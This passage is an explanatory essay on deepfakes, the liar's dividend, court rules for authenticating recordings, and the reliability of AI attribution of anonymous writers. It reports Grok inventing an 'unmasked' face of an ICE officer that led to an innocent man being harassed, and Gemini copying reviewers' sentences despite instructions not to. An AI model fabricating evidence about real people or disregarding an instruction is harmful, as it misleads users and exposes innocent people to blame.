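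People do little better with other kinds of fakes. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners mistook an AI voice clone for the real speaker about 80 percent of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time. In an online quiz that Microsoft researchers reported the same year, more than 12,500 people judged whether images were photographs or AI-generated, and were right 62 percent of the time.

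Researchers have done much less work on documents, which are what Kestrel posted. A fake face can blink oddly and a fake voice can sound flat, but a test report is a table of numbers under a letterhead, and a reader who doesn't know the laboratory has almost nothing to inspect. People do use AI to fake documents. AppZen, whose software checks expense claims, told the Financial Times in 2025 that AI-made receipts were about 14 percent of the fraudulent documents it saw that September, up from none a year earlier.

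### Does software do any better?

Shykula and colleagues ran nine published deepfake detectors on the same clips and measured how often each gave a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real clip. Random guessing would achieve 50 percent. The nine detectors scored between 76 and 94 percent on a collection of older face-swap videos, but between 44 and 70 percent on the new clips. The detector that did best on the older videos fell from 94.3 to 49.8 percent. On fakes from the commercial video generators it fell to 34.5 percent, meaning it usually rated the real clip as more suspicious than the fake.

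The test was deliberately hard. All nine detectors had been trained on a collection of face-swap videos published in 2019, and none had been trained on the new kind of fake. Detectors can do well on fakes that resemble their training material, and Microsoft said that one of its own detectors classified more than 95 percent of the quiz images correctly. But new generators come out every few months, and their fakes may not resemble that material.

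Even a good detector can cast doubt on genuine evidence. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of fakes and 95 percent of real clips, and one clip in 100 is fake. Out of 10,000 clips, it would flag about 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real clips, so roughly five out of six flagged clips would be real. Anybody who wanted to discredit a genuine recording could also run it through several detectors and publish only a score that suggests it is fake.

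### What happens when a politician cries "fake"

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024, *The Liar's Dividend*) ran the largest experiments on the liar's dividend. Their five experiments, conducted between February 2021 and November 2022, included 15,287 American adults. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. The researchers took the text from a transcript of the video so that the content would match. None of the four politicians was in office or running for it.

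The researchers then showed some participants a response they had written for the politician, which made a false claim of misinformation. Other participants saw no response. The false claim either played on uncertainty, suggesting that nobody can tell what's real any more, or blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally round.

Both claims worked against written reports. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, and a claim of misinformation cut that to between 32 and 34 percent. Claiming misinformation also worked better than apologising and at least as well as a plain denial, so it is unclear how much it adds to simply denying the event.

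The claims mostly failed against video. Playing on uncertainty did not raise support for the politicians in either of the two experiments that used video. Blaming opponents had no effect in 2021, but in 2022 it raised support by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), compared with 0.21 for the same claim against text. Schiff and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the change, including that the second experiment took place just after an election, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and that more people had heard of deepfakes by then. The share who hadn't heard of them fell from 22 to 8 percent.

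The claims raised support fairly consistently, but they didn't consistently lower belief in the scandal or, in general, reduce trust in the media. This complicates the idea that the dividend comes from confusion. Some supporters may have wanted an excuse to keep their support more than they wanted an explanation.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought the reassuring result on video was premature. In early 2024 they ran an online study in German with 182 people. Each participant watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech, and was asked to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake.

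The two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale of leadership ability after falsely calling the video fake, and 2.97 and 3.01 after apologising. The gap was nearly one standard deviation, about five times what the American experiments found for text. People who read the lie were also more likely to think the video had been manipulated. Trust in the media didn't differ between the groups.

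The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. The American video experiments compared the lie with silence, and the German one compared it with an apology. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work confirms that it happened, so part of the lie's advantage in the German study may reflect the harm done by confessing. This fits the finding that only about a sixth of the advantage came from people believing the video was fake. Including a silent politician in the German experiment would have separated the benefit of lying from the harm of confessing.

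Other differences probably matter too. About half of the videos in the American study were somewhat familiar to viewers, who may have already made up their minds, while the German participants mostly knew neither the politicians nor the incidents. A slurred voice seems easier to fake than a whole offensive remark. The German participants also watched in 2024, when fakes were more convincing and more widely known. The German sample was small and nearly two thirds of it were students, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. People can disbelieve a genuine video on the word of the person it embarrasses, at least when they know nothing else about that person.

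Fact-checking can remove the gain from crying "fake". That helps anyone with an independent checker who has access to the original recording, the people who were in the room, or other footage of the event. But the best-placed checker for Kestrel's reports would be the company's own laboratory. Kestrel's evidence is also written, and crying "fake" worked best against written evidence.

### Outside the laboratory

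In March 2026, during the war with Iran, rumours spread online that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. When a genuine video of him speaking appeared, people called it AI-generated and pointed to what looked like a sixth finger on one hand. Netanyahu then released a film of himself in a café, and some viewers dismissed that too. Techblog's Greek article *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI", 2026) includes this among cases of real footage rejected as fake. Viewers had learned to spot fakes by looking for malformed hands, and that rule led them to reject a real recording.

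Officials can produce the same doubt without naming specific images. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of amplifying AI-generated imagery of the unrest. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he didn't identify the images he meant. Some may well have been fake, but viewers who believed him had no way to tell which clips on their phones to disbelieve. His claim resembled the one that played on uncertainty in the American experiments, except that nobody could check it.

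Examples of people believing fake evidence are easy to find. In the summer of 2025, an AI-generated clip of rabbits bouncing on a garden trampoline at night, which looked like home security footage, drew more than 200 million views on TikTok. Many people said afterwards that it had fooled them. They had little reason to doubt it and lost nothing by believing it.

Fakes that show real people or real disasters are less harmless. In August 2026 an account on X posted an AI-generated video of a flood destroying a village street in Nepal on the day of an actual flood there. In October another account shared a clip of the philanthropist Susan Dell dancing and insisted that it wasn't AI. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) established that the clip had first appeared on Instagram with notices saying it was AI-generated. The Dell clip shows that a label on a fake can disappear the first time somebody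 copies it, but neither case shows how many people were fooled.

Full Fact's *What's the harm* (2026) reports that AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything the British organisation checks. Its staff choose which claims to examine, so that share is a poor guide to what people see in a normal day. Full Fact also asks how many of these fakes do any harm.

### Is this new?

Regina Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) starts from the fact that most of what people know comes from what others tell them. Recordings keep those others honest in two ways. They can settle a dispute, as when a tape contradicts a minister's account of a meeting. They also give anyone who might have been recorded a reason not to lie, even if no recording is ever played. Rini worries that convincing fakes will weaken both effects, the second less noticeably than the first.

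Don Fallis makes a related argument in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021). He argues that a video carries information to the extent that it is more likely to exist if the event it shows happened than if it didn't. As fakes become common, every video carries less information, including the genuine ones. The earlier bribery calculation is a numerical example. Fallis's point holds even if no one is deceived, since a careful viewer who believes nothing false may still have lost a way of learning what is true.

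Joshua Habgood-Coote, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), thinks this gets the history wrong. People have faked photographs for almost as long as they have taken them. In 1869 a New York judge released William Mumler, who sold portraits in which customers' dead relatives appeared as ghosts, because the prosecution couldn't prove how he made them. Habgood-Coote argues that photographs and films were never trustworthy on their own. People could rely on them because photographers, editors and archivists followed rules about how to make and handle them, and punished those who broke the rules. If he is right, better fakes are a problem for those professions to solve, as they have solved earlier ones.

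Survey evidence gives him some support. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed Americans an invented political scandal as a deepfake video, as audio or as text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, but the video misled people no more than the audio or text did. A society that has coped with false headlines might therefore be able to cope with false videos too.

However, that finding doesn't really answer Rini and Fallis, who worry about trust in real videos, because the survey measured how many people believed a fake one. If a video now persuades people no better than a headline, it has already lost the special standing that let it settle disputes between conflicting accounts. The fakes in the survey were also made around 2020, when fakes were much cruder than they are now.

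Habgood-Coote's argument seems right about where trust in recordings came from, and Fallis's about how easily made fakes affect a clip that has nothing else to support it. Much then depends on whether the institutions adapt, and how fast. The signs in journalism are mixed. The journalists and investigators interviewed for *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) say that checking footage is getting harder because of AI manipulation, a shrinking supply of footage to work with, and rising costs.

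### Fakes and false alarms in court

Courts can check whether something is genuine more thoroughly than newsrooms can, because they can question witnesses under oath and order people to hand over original files. Yet American federal courts require little proof to admit an exhibit. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is what that side says it is. Testimony from someone who was there is usually enough. The jury then decides whether to believe the recording.

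The arrangement assumes that judges and jurors can tell real evidence from synthetic, or at least notice when they can't. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes this as an unstated premise of the rules. Viewers in the *DF26* test caught about half of the fakes, which is a reason to doubt the premise.

In September 2025, a judge in Alameda County, California, dismissed a housing lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted AI-generated video as a real witness's testimony. The judge spotted the fake, which was poorly made, with a flat voice and a face that kept repeating the same expressions.

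In a more worrying case in Texas, a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings of something that never happened, and a person was indicted in federal court based on them. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explaining why. The fabrication came out in court only later, at the informant's own sentencing for obstructing justice. It isn't known whether the informant used AI, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught the fabrication.

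Dismissing genuine evidence in court as fake is sometimes called the deepfake defence. The family of Walter Huang, who died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed with its driver-assistance system on, wanted to ask Elon Musk about his recorded remarks on the system's safety. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk couldn't remember making them and that famous people are often the subject of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge called this argument deeply troubling because it would let any public figure disown what they had said on camera, and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the remarks under oath.

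In the New York case *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), the defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the jury found for the defendant. The court reversed the judgment, but only after a second round of litigation, and a plaintiff with less money might have given up.

So far, few federal judges have seen a litigant challenge evidence as a deepfake. In January 2026 the research arm of the federal courts surveyed them, and only 15 of the 931 who replied had dealt with such a challenge to a photograph, video or audio recording. Most of the 15 had seen it once. The survey couldn't count fakes that nobody questioned, and it left out state courts, which hear most family disputes. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who described family cases as a hotbed for fabricated images.

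The judiciary has been working on two rules that people often confuse. Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone agrees came from a machine, such as a program's estimate of how similar two works of art are. If one side presented this evidence without an expert witness, the evidence would have to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes for the federal courts, published the proposal for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 it decided not to send the rule forward. It has rewritten the text, which would need a new round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect for more than three years.

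Rule 707 wouldn't deal with a forged video that someone passes off as real. For that the committee has a working draft of another rule, 901(c), which it has never published for comment. It has two steps:

1. A party who says that an exhibit is an AI fabrication must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Simply calling it a deepfake gets nowhere.
2. If the party does so, the other side must persuade the judge that the exhibit is more likely than not genuine. A witness who says "I was there" will not normally be enough, since a good fake can fool witnesses too.

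The first step is aimed at people like Tesla's lawyers, and the second at people like the Texas informant. The committee is holding the draft in reserve for now because courts have had so few cases. Waiting is reasonable because the problem may change, but it relies on somebody noticing the fakes that reach court in the meantime.

The committee returned to the subject on 15 October 2026 with a panel of experts. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the judges she did not expect science ever to provide a way to detect AI images. Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic material. Their companies make such models, so they know the subject well. But they also work on systems for labelling AI content, which gives them some reason to want courts to rely on labels instead.

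The committee's legal adviser, Daniel Capra, has suggested eight things that might justify a challenge under the first step, including missing metadata (the technical details stored with a file), an absent original and gaps in the record of who held the file. By Brinsa's count, a person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the exhibit itself. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. Until they adopt something, federal courts will hold forged videos to the same low standard as genuine ones.

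## How far can a claim that someone wrote an anonymous text be trusted?

If the company that makes the insulin pumps ran Kestrel's posts through an AI system and got an engineer's name, it would have an attribution claim (a claim that a particular person wrote, said or did something), but no confession or witness. The system might have picked the wrong engineer, or the writer might have imitated a colleague they disliked. The company's claim needs checking as much as the leaked test reports do.

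### How many of the names are right?

Outside the researchers' tests, many anonymous accounts belong to people who aren't on the list an investigator searches. If a ministry compares anonymous forum accounts with a register of schoolteachers, most of the accounts will belong to people who don't teach, and the system will be wrong whenever it matches a non-teacher's account to a teacher.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision that takes this into account:

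Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

- π (the Greek letter pi) is the base rate, here the share of the accounts under investigation whose owner is in the list.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the same thing as recall. Among accounts whose owner is in the list, it is the share that the system links to the right person.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of those same accounts that the system links to the wrong person.
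- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, concerns accounts whose owner is not in the list. It is the share of them that the system links to anybody at all.

The fraction is the number of correct names divided by the total number of names. Suppose somebody searches 100,000 accounts using a system with a TPR of 45 percent and an FMR and FPIR of 0.5 percent each. These rates are invented, though the TPR is close to the rate in the LinkedIn test.

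| Accounts whose owner is in the list | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (π = 100%) | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 1,000 (π = 1%) | 450 | 500 | 47% |
| 100 (π = 0.1%) | 45 | 500 | 8% |

The system makes about 500 mistakes every time, so its precision falls sharply as the number of correct matches shrinks. A government that screened ten million accounts at these rates would attribute about 50,000 of them to the wrong people. Because the system links accounts to people who resemble the writer, the innocent people it names would tend to share a dissident's town, trade or circle of friends.

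The invented error rates are also lower than some measured ones. The agent that searched the open web for 338 Hacker News users named the wrong person 25 times, a false match rate of 7.4 percent. All 338 had a findable identity, so the experiment could not measure how often the agent would name somebody when the real owner had left no trace. If it did so 7.4 percent of the time, and only one account in ten had a findable owner, slightly fewer than half of the names it gave would be right.

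### Does a stricter cut-off solve the problem?

Lermen and colleagues reply that an investigator who expects few real matches can raise the cut-off for accepting one. They tested this on about 5,000 Reddit users who had a match among 10,000 candidates and another 5,000 who did not, then calculated the results for other proportions of users with a match. By their calculation, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a strict enough cut-off would keep 90 percent of accepted matches correct and still identify about 9 percent of the users who had one.

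This suggests that mass unmasking could be useful even when few accounts have a match, since nine percent of a country's findable critics could be a lot of people. But the 90 percent precision figure rests on very little data. When one account in 10,000 has a match, 90 percent precision requires the system to wrongly name someone for no more than about one unmatched account in a million, and the researchers tested only 5,000 unmatched accounts. A single mistake among those would have cut the calculated precision to about 4 percent, so the 90 percent figure must come from a cut-off at which they saw no mistakes.

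Finding no false matches in 5,000 attempts is compatible with an actual rate as high as about one in 1,700. At that rate, fewer than 2 percent of the names would be right. The researchers call their conclusion a conjecture, and the real precision could be anywhere between these figures. An investigator would also need to know the base rate to choose the right cut-off, and Lermen and colleagues note that it is usually unknown.

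### Why an employer is better placed than a stranger

Kestrel is very probably one of the 60 or so people who could have opened the test reports, so π is close to 100 percent for the employer. At the rates in the table, about 99 percent of the names would be right. Precision would stay above 98 percent even if there were a one-in-five chance that an outsider, such as an auditor, had leaked the pages.

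The main risk for the employer is confusing one engineer with another, since colleagues are harder to tell apart than strangers. If the system named the right engineer 45 percent of the time, the wrong one 10 percent of the time and no one otherwise, nearly one in five of its accusations would be against an innocent colleague. The employer can check for these mistakes using records that a stranger wouldn't have, such as who opened the files and who was on a plane when Kestrel posted.

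The company loses this advantage if it asks a broader question, such as which of its staff criticise it anonymously anywhere online. Suppose it checks 100,000 accounts on forums about medical devices, and 100 of them belong to its employees. This is the case in the last row of the table, and about eleven in twelve of the accounts it traced to its staff would belong to somebody else.

### Attributions that held up

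The best-known success in identifying an author from style concerns the Federalist Papers, 12 of which were claimed by both Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. In the early 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted ordinary words such as "upon" and "whilst", which writers use without much thought whatever the subject. Hamilton wrote "upon" about three times in every thousand words, and Madison hardly ever did. Mosteller and Wallace turned the differences in word use into likelihood ratios and multiplied them. The combined odds favored Madison for all 12 essays, and were about 80 to 1 in the weakest case, No. 55.

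Few investigators have conditions as good as Mosteller and Wallace had. There were only two serious candidates, both had left plenty of signed writing of the same kind, and historians already favoured Madison for other reasons. Mosteller and Wallace still warned against taking their most extreme odds literally, because a statistical model can be wrong in ways that its own calculations leave out.

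The FBI faced a far larger pool of possible authors when it was looking for the Unabomber, whose parcel bombs had killed three people. In 1995 The Washington Post printed his 35,000-word manifesto, and thousands of people suggested suspects. David Kaczynski recognised the ideas of his brother Ted, along with phrases such as "cool-headed logicians", and gave investigators some of Ted's old letters and an essay. The FBI's comparison of these with the manifesto helped persuade a judge to issue a search warrant. In Ted's cabin in Montana, agents found bomb parts and a draft of the manifesto. The similarities in the writing justified the search, but the evidence in the cabin was much stronger proof.

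In 2013 The Sunday Times received an anonymous tip that J.K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by the unknown Robert Galbraith. Its reporters noticed that Galbraith and Rowling shared an agent and a publisher. The computer scientist Patrick Juola then compared the book with novels by Rowling and three other British crime writers, using features such as word lengths and common pairs of words. The individual tests were not conclusive, but Rowling was the only author who was consistently among the closest matches. When the newspaper asked her, she admitted that she had written the book.

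In each of these cases, somebody had a short list of names before the analysis of style began, so π in the formula was already high. Mosteller and Wallace had two candidates from the historical record, the FBI had a brother's suspicion and the newspaper had a tip. People who paste an anonymous post into a chatbot are asking for something closer to a comparison with everyone who has ever published, and nobody identified Kaczynski or Rowling that way.

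### Confident attributions that failed

Donald Foster, an English professor at Vassar College, has publicly made both correct and incorrect claims about who wrote a text. In 1996 he named the journalist Joe Klein as the author of *Primary Colors*, an anonymous novel about a presidential campaign. Klein denied it for months, then admitted it after The Washington Post matched his handwriting to notes on a manuscript. Foster had also argued that Shakespeare wrote "A Funeral Elegy", a 1612 poem signed "W.S.", and several publishers added it to their collected editions of Shakespeare. In 2002 he conceded that the poem was probably by the playwright John Ford.

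Foster's most damaging mistake concerned the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. In a 2003 *Vanity Fair* article, he gave textual and other reasons to suspect Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at an army laboratory. Hatfill sued, and the two sides settled. The Justice Department cleared Hatfill in 2008. Readers who knew only about Foster's work on *Primary Colors* would have had good reason to trust his later claims.

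Other attributions remain unresolved. The novelist who publishes as Elena Ferrante has never confirmed a real name. In 2016 the journalist Claudio Gatti traced payments from Ferrante's publisher to Anita Raja, a translator. Scholars working with the University of Padua then compared the novels with those of about 40 Italian authors. Several methods found the closest match to be Domenico Starnone, Raja's husband, who has denied writing them. The comparison could not have identified Raja, because she had published no novels. A comparison of style can only identify someone whose writing is included, and the closest match may still be the wrong person.

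Chatbots have the same weakness, and the user can't see which candidates they considered. Kelsey Piper reports in The Argument that Claude recognised her as the author of a school progress report, but ChatGPT attributed it to Freddie deBoer and Gemini to Duncan Sabien, both also writers. A manager who asked only ChatGPT would have been given the wrong name with no sign of the error.

The person asking can also influence the answer by accident. A reader who tried to repeat Piper's test kept getting other writers' names, most of which were on a list of favourite authors in the reader's chatbot settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude named Piper every time. A manager who mentions a suspect while pasting in Kestrel's posts might get the suspect's name back for the same reason.

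### The face in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026 an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The officer wore a mask in the eyewitness videos, but within hours people were sharing pictures of him without it. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), the pictures appeared to come from Grok, xAI's chatbot, after users on X had asked it to "unmask" him.

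Grok had no footage of the lower half of the officer's face, so it made that half up. Digital forensics expert Hany Farid told reporters that AI enhancement of faces is unreliable even under much better conditions. In FOX 21's *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online*, he said that neither AI nor any other technique could accurately reconstruct a half-covered face.

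People online then named the officer as "Steve Grove". A man called Steven Grove owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and PolitiFact (2026) noted that he looks like the man in the generated pictures. Messages flooded his Facebook account. According to Gizmodo, he told a local newspaper that he didn't live in Minnesota, didn't work for ICE and had 20 inches of hair. Another Steve Grove runs the Star Tribune, the Minneapolis newspaper, and Gizmodo suggests the rumour may have started with him. IBTimes UK's *AI Misidentification Surge After Renee Good Shooting* (2026) cites WIRED reporting that two of the names in circulation had no apparent connection to anyone at ICE.

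Grove's resemblance to the pictures probably made the rumour more convincing, but it was almost no evidence for it. Grok had invented the mouth and jaw, so the officer was no more likely to match them than any other man with similar eyes, and that part of the match has a likelihood ratio of about one. In a country of more than 300 million people, somebody will resemble an invented face.

Journalists identified the officer by matching a public statement to a court record. Vice President JD Vance had said that the officer was dragged by a car the previous June. PolitiFact reports that the details matched a federal court filing that named the officer as Jonathan Ross. The Department of Homeland Security declined to name him. AI agents also combine scattered public facts, but in this case anyone could look up the filing and check the match.

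### Can someone forge another person's style?

Those mistakes were unintentional, but somebody could also write a text so that other people will blame it on a particular person. Murderers have done this without AI. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) mentions several who sent messages from their victims' phones to make families believe that the victims were alive. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife, Debbie, on a trip around the world and wrote emails in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists caught him partly because he put them in different places in a sentence than she did.

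Zeng and Nini tested whether a language model could imitate another person's writing better than Starbuck did. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, rewrite texts in the style of real people, using text messages, tweets and emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. Their instructions ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several versions and voted on the best. They then gave the results to six programs that estimate whether two texts have the same author, expressed as a likelihood ratio.

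The forgeries mostly failed, and elaborate instructions worked no better than simple ones. The programs rejected the fake tweets with the most confidence and the fake emails with the least, and one program's results were often inconclusive. Two of the programs rejected the forgeries more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini think this is partly because people repeat themselves. GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it was imitating, so its text contained too few of their favourite phrases.

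*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) also found a gap between AI imitations and a person's real writing. On its scale of similarity between texts, two pieces by the same person scored 0.756 on average and pieces by different people scored 0.626. AI imitations scored between 0.484 and 0.508 against the real writing of the person imitated, so they were less like it than a stranger's writing was on average.

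In *PersonalBench* (2026), which covers 50 authors and 1,000 generated texts, the model's imitations differed depending on whom it was copying, but the paper describes these differences as variations within the model's own style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) likewise found that models often fall back on a generic style when they imitate ordinary people.

More recent models have done somewhat better, though not always by legitimate means. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three product reviews by the same person and asked for a new one about a different kind of product. They did this for 100 reviewers and counted an imitation as successful if it was close enough to the samples to pass their test for shared authorship. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5 percent of the time, Claude Opus 2.5 percent and Grok 1.5 percent.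 Two GPT models and DeepSeek never succeeded.

Gemini mostly succeeded by copying. Its reviews contained about 700 sentences identical to ones in the samples under each of two sets of instructions, one of which told it not to copy. The researchers found only 58 identical sentences when they compared the reviewers' genuine reviews with one another. Anyone who has the samples can spot this kind of forgery. But if a manager built a fake post from an engineer's private emails, an outside examiner might never see those emails.

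Gupta and Ishihara had also picked the 100 reviewers with the most consistent styles, and found that more consistent writers were easier to imitate. The success rates might therefore be lower for people whose writing varies more. An unusual style made no reliable difference to how easily a writer could be imitated.

In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) used small, freely available models to rewrite other people's fan fiction in the style of five prolific authors, then tested whether an authorship program would accept the results as the target authors' own work. On average it accepted about half, and the highest success rate was 78 percent. For four of the five authors, three sample stories worked better than the full set.

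Both kinds of result can be true. Alperin and colleagues attacked a single program, which judged passages of around 250 words. Zeng and Nini used six programs with very different designs, and a forgery that fools one may not fool the others. These results suggest that a forger can sometimes fool one automatic test, but that an examiner who runs several is much harder to fool.

However, nearly all of these experiments tested low-effort forgery. Even if only one attempt in forty gets past a program, a forger with a copy of it can keep trying until one succeeds. Gupta and Ishihara say that researchers still need to test forgers who actively try to evade detection. The models tested are also ageing. GPT-4o is more than two years old, and the ones Gupta and Ishihara tested date from the winter of 2025–26.

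Most forgeries would never reach an expert. Forensic analysis exposed Starbuck's emails, but only after they had deceived his wife's family and friends. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on individual people's writing and gave it a store of their personal memories. In blind conversations, people took the model for the human 44 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the best system that relied on instructions alone. A personnel department that receives a screenshot of a hostile post attributed to one of its engineers is in much the same position as the people in those conversations, but has less opportunity to ask questions.

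These studies tested whether a model can copy how someone writes. The ETH Zurich method relies mainly on what people write about, which is probably easier to fake. Someone who knows that a colleague cycles, trained in Leeds and dislikes a certain supplier could mention all three in posts from an anonymous account, and an AI system might well identify the colleague as the account's owner. None of these forgery experiments planted biographical details to see whether a system would identify the wrong person, so nobody knows how well this would work.

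Comparing styles can also miss the real author. Alperin and colleagues had language models paraphrase texts to hide who wrote them, and the best methods made the program miss up to 92 percent of the true matches. If an engineer could have used a chatbot to rewrite the posts, a mismatch in style gives an employer very weak evidence that the engineer didn't write them.

### What a careful attribution should state

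Someone who claims to have unmasked an anonymous writer should be able to give four kinds of information:

1. The candidate pool. Who was on the list, who drew it up, and how likely is it that the real author is missing from it?
2. Error rates. How often does the method name the right person, the wrong person, and somebody when the real author isn't in the pool? The figures should come from texts like the one in question, since a rate measured on Hacker News is a poor guide to staff emails.
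3. Alternatives. Who came second, and how close were they? Could a colleague with the same vocabulary have written it, or several people, or a forger?
4. Independent evidence. What points to the same person that the method didn't already use?

For Kestrel, a careful version might read as follows. Sixty employees and four auditors had access to the reports, but the company had no samples of the auditors' writing. In trials on staff emails by known authors, the system named the right person 45 times in 100 and the wrong one 10 times. It ranked this engineer first and a colleague on the same team a close second. File records show that both opened the reports in the week before the leak. From this version, a reader can see that the engineer is a reasonable suspect but that the evidence is too weak to justify a dismissal. That would be hard to see if the company said only that AI had identified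 the leaker.

Independent evidence can make even a very weak identification probable. In the last row of the table, the odds that the name was right were only 9 to 100. Suppose one of the anonymous posts mentions that the writer spent a certain night in hospital, and the named person did too. If only one in 100 people on the list spent that night in hospital, the likelihood ratio is 100, which raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. This works only if the post about the hospital was not part of the system's input. If it was, the hospital stay may already have contributed to the match, and an investigator who counts it again will be far too confident.

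Detroit police have accepted a rule of this kind for facial recognition. In 2020 they arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software had linked blurry shop footage to his driver's licence photograph. He was innocent. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone on a facial recognition result without independent evidence. Private employers don't have to meet that standard before acting on a chatbot's guess. In most American states they can dismiss employees on a mistaken suspicion, unless a specific law or contract protects them.

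## Does fear of being identified silence dissent?

An engineer who knows that a company can dismiss staff on a chatbot's guess might decide not to speak out as Kestrel. The company would then have nobody to accuse, and the pump reports would stay in its files. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, which means that people give up lawful speech or inquiry because they fear being watched, identified or punished.

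### Measuring what people didn't say

For decades, scholars doubted that anyone could measure this chilling effect, because a post that nobody wrote leaves no record. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) recounts that Frederick Schauer, who gave the theory one of its classic statements in 1978, admitted that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". Daniel Solove later explained that if researchers take people's word that they kept quiet, anyone can claim to have been chilled, but if researchers demand proof, hardly anyone can supply it.

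Surveys are still the easiest way to study this, and their results vary a lot. In 2013 the writers' organisation PEN America surveyed more than 500 American writers. Sixteen percent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of government surveillance, and 28 percent had cut back on social media. PEN was campaigning against surveillance at the time, and writers who cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply. Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* cites a 2007 survey in which 89 percent of Muslim Americans said they had not changed how they used the internet, although they had more reason than most to think the government was watching.

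Researchers can also compare what people did before and after an event that made them feel watched. They have most often used the June 2013 leak by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). His documents showed that the agency collected data from large internet companies under a programme called PRISM. People quickly learned that the government might see what they looked up, while the law and its penalties stayed the same.

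### Searches and encyclopaedia articles after Snowden

For a study of Google searches, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker collected 282 search terms, some from a Homeland Security list of words that its staff monitored on social media, and asked people to rate how likely each was to get the searcher into trouble with the government or with a friend. They downloaded weekly 2013 figures for the United States and its ten largest trading partners from Google Trends, which shows how popular a search is relative to others. According to Tucker's summary in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, US searches for terms likely to cause trouble with the government fell by around 5 percent. Marthews, who ran a campaign group on surveillance, had expected an effect, but Tucker had not.

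Some news reports said Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called that a wild exaggeration of a small but definite change. Google Trends reports an index, not a count, so it can't show how many people stopped searching.

Wikipedia publishes actual view counts, which is one reason Penney used it. He took 48 articles matching a Homeland Security list of terrorism-related keywords. The list included plainly sensitive topics, such as "Dirty bomb" and "Car bomb", but also "Nigeria" and "Pirates". He asked 415 people to rate the topics from 1 to 5. They didn't think reading about them would cause trouble with the government (average 1.95), but were somewhat more inclined to avoid the topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online (2.62).

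Penney then compared monthly views from January 2012 to May 2013 with views from June 2013 to August 2014. He used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after. There was a sudden drop if the second line starts lower than the first one ended, and a change in trend if the slopes differ.

| Wikipedia articles | Change in June 2013 | Monthly trend before and after |
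|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | Down more than 30% | Rising before, no significant change |
| 47, leaving out "Hamas" | Down just under 25% | Rising by 41,000 views, then falling by 26,000 |
| 30 that raters found most sensitive | Down about 26% | Rising by 26,000 views, then falling by 12,000 |
| 25 on domestic security agencies | No significant change | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | Down about 15% | Rising before and after |

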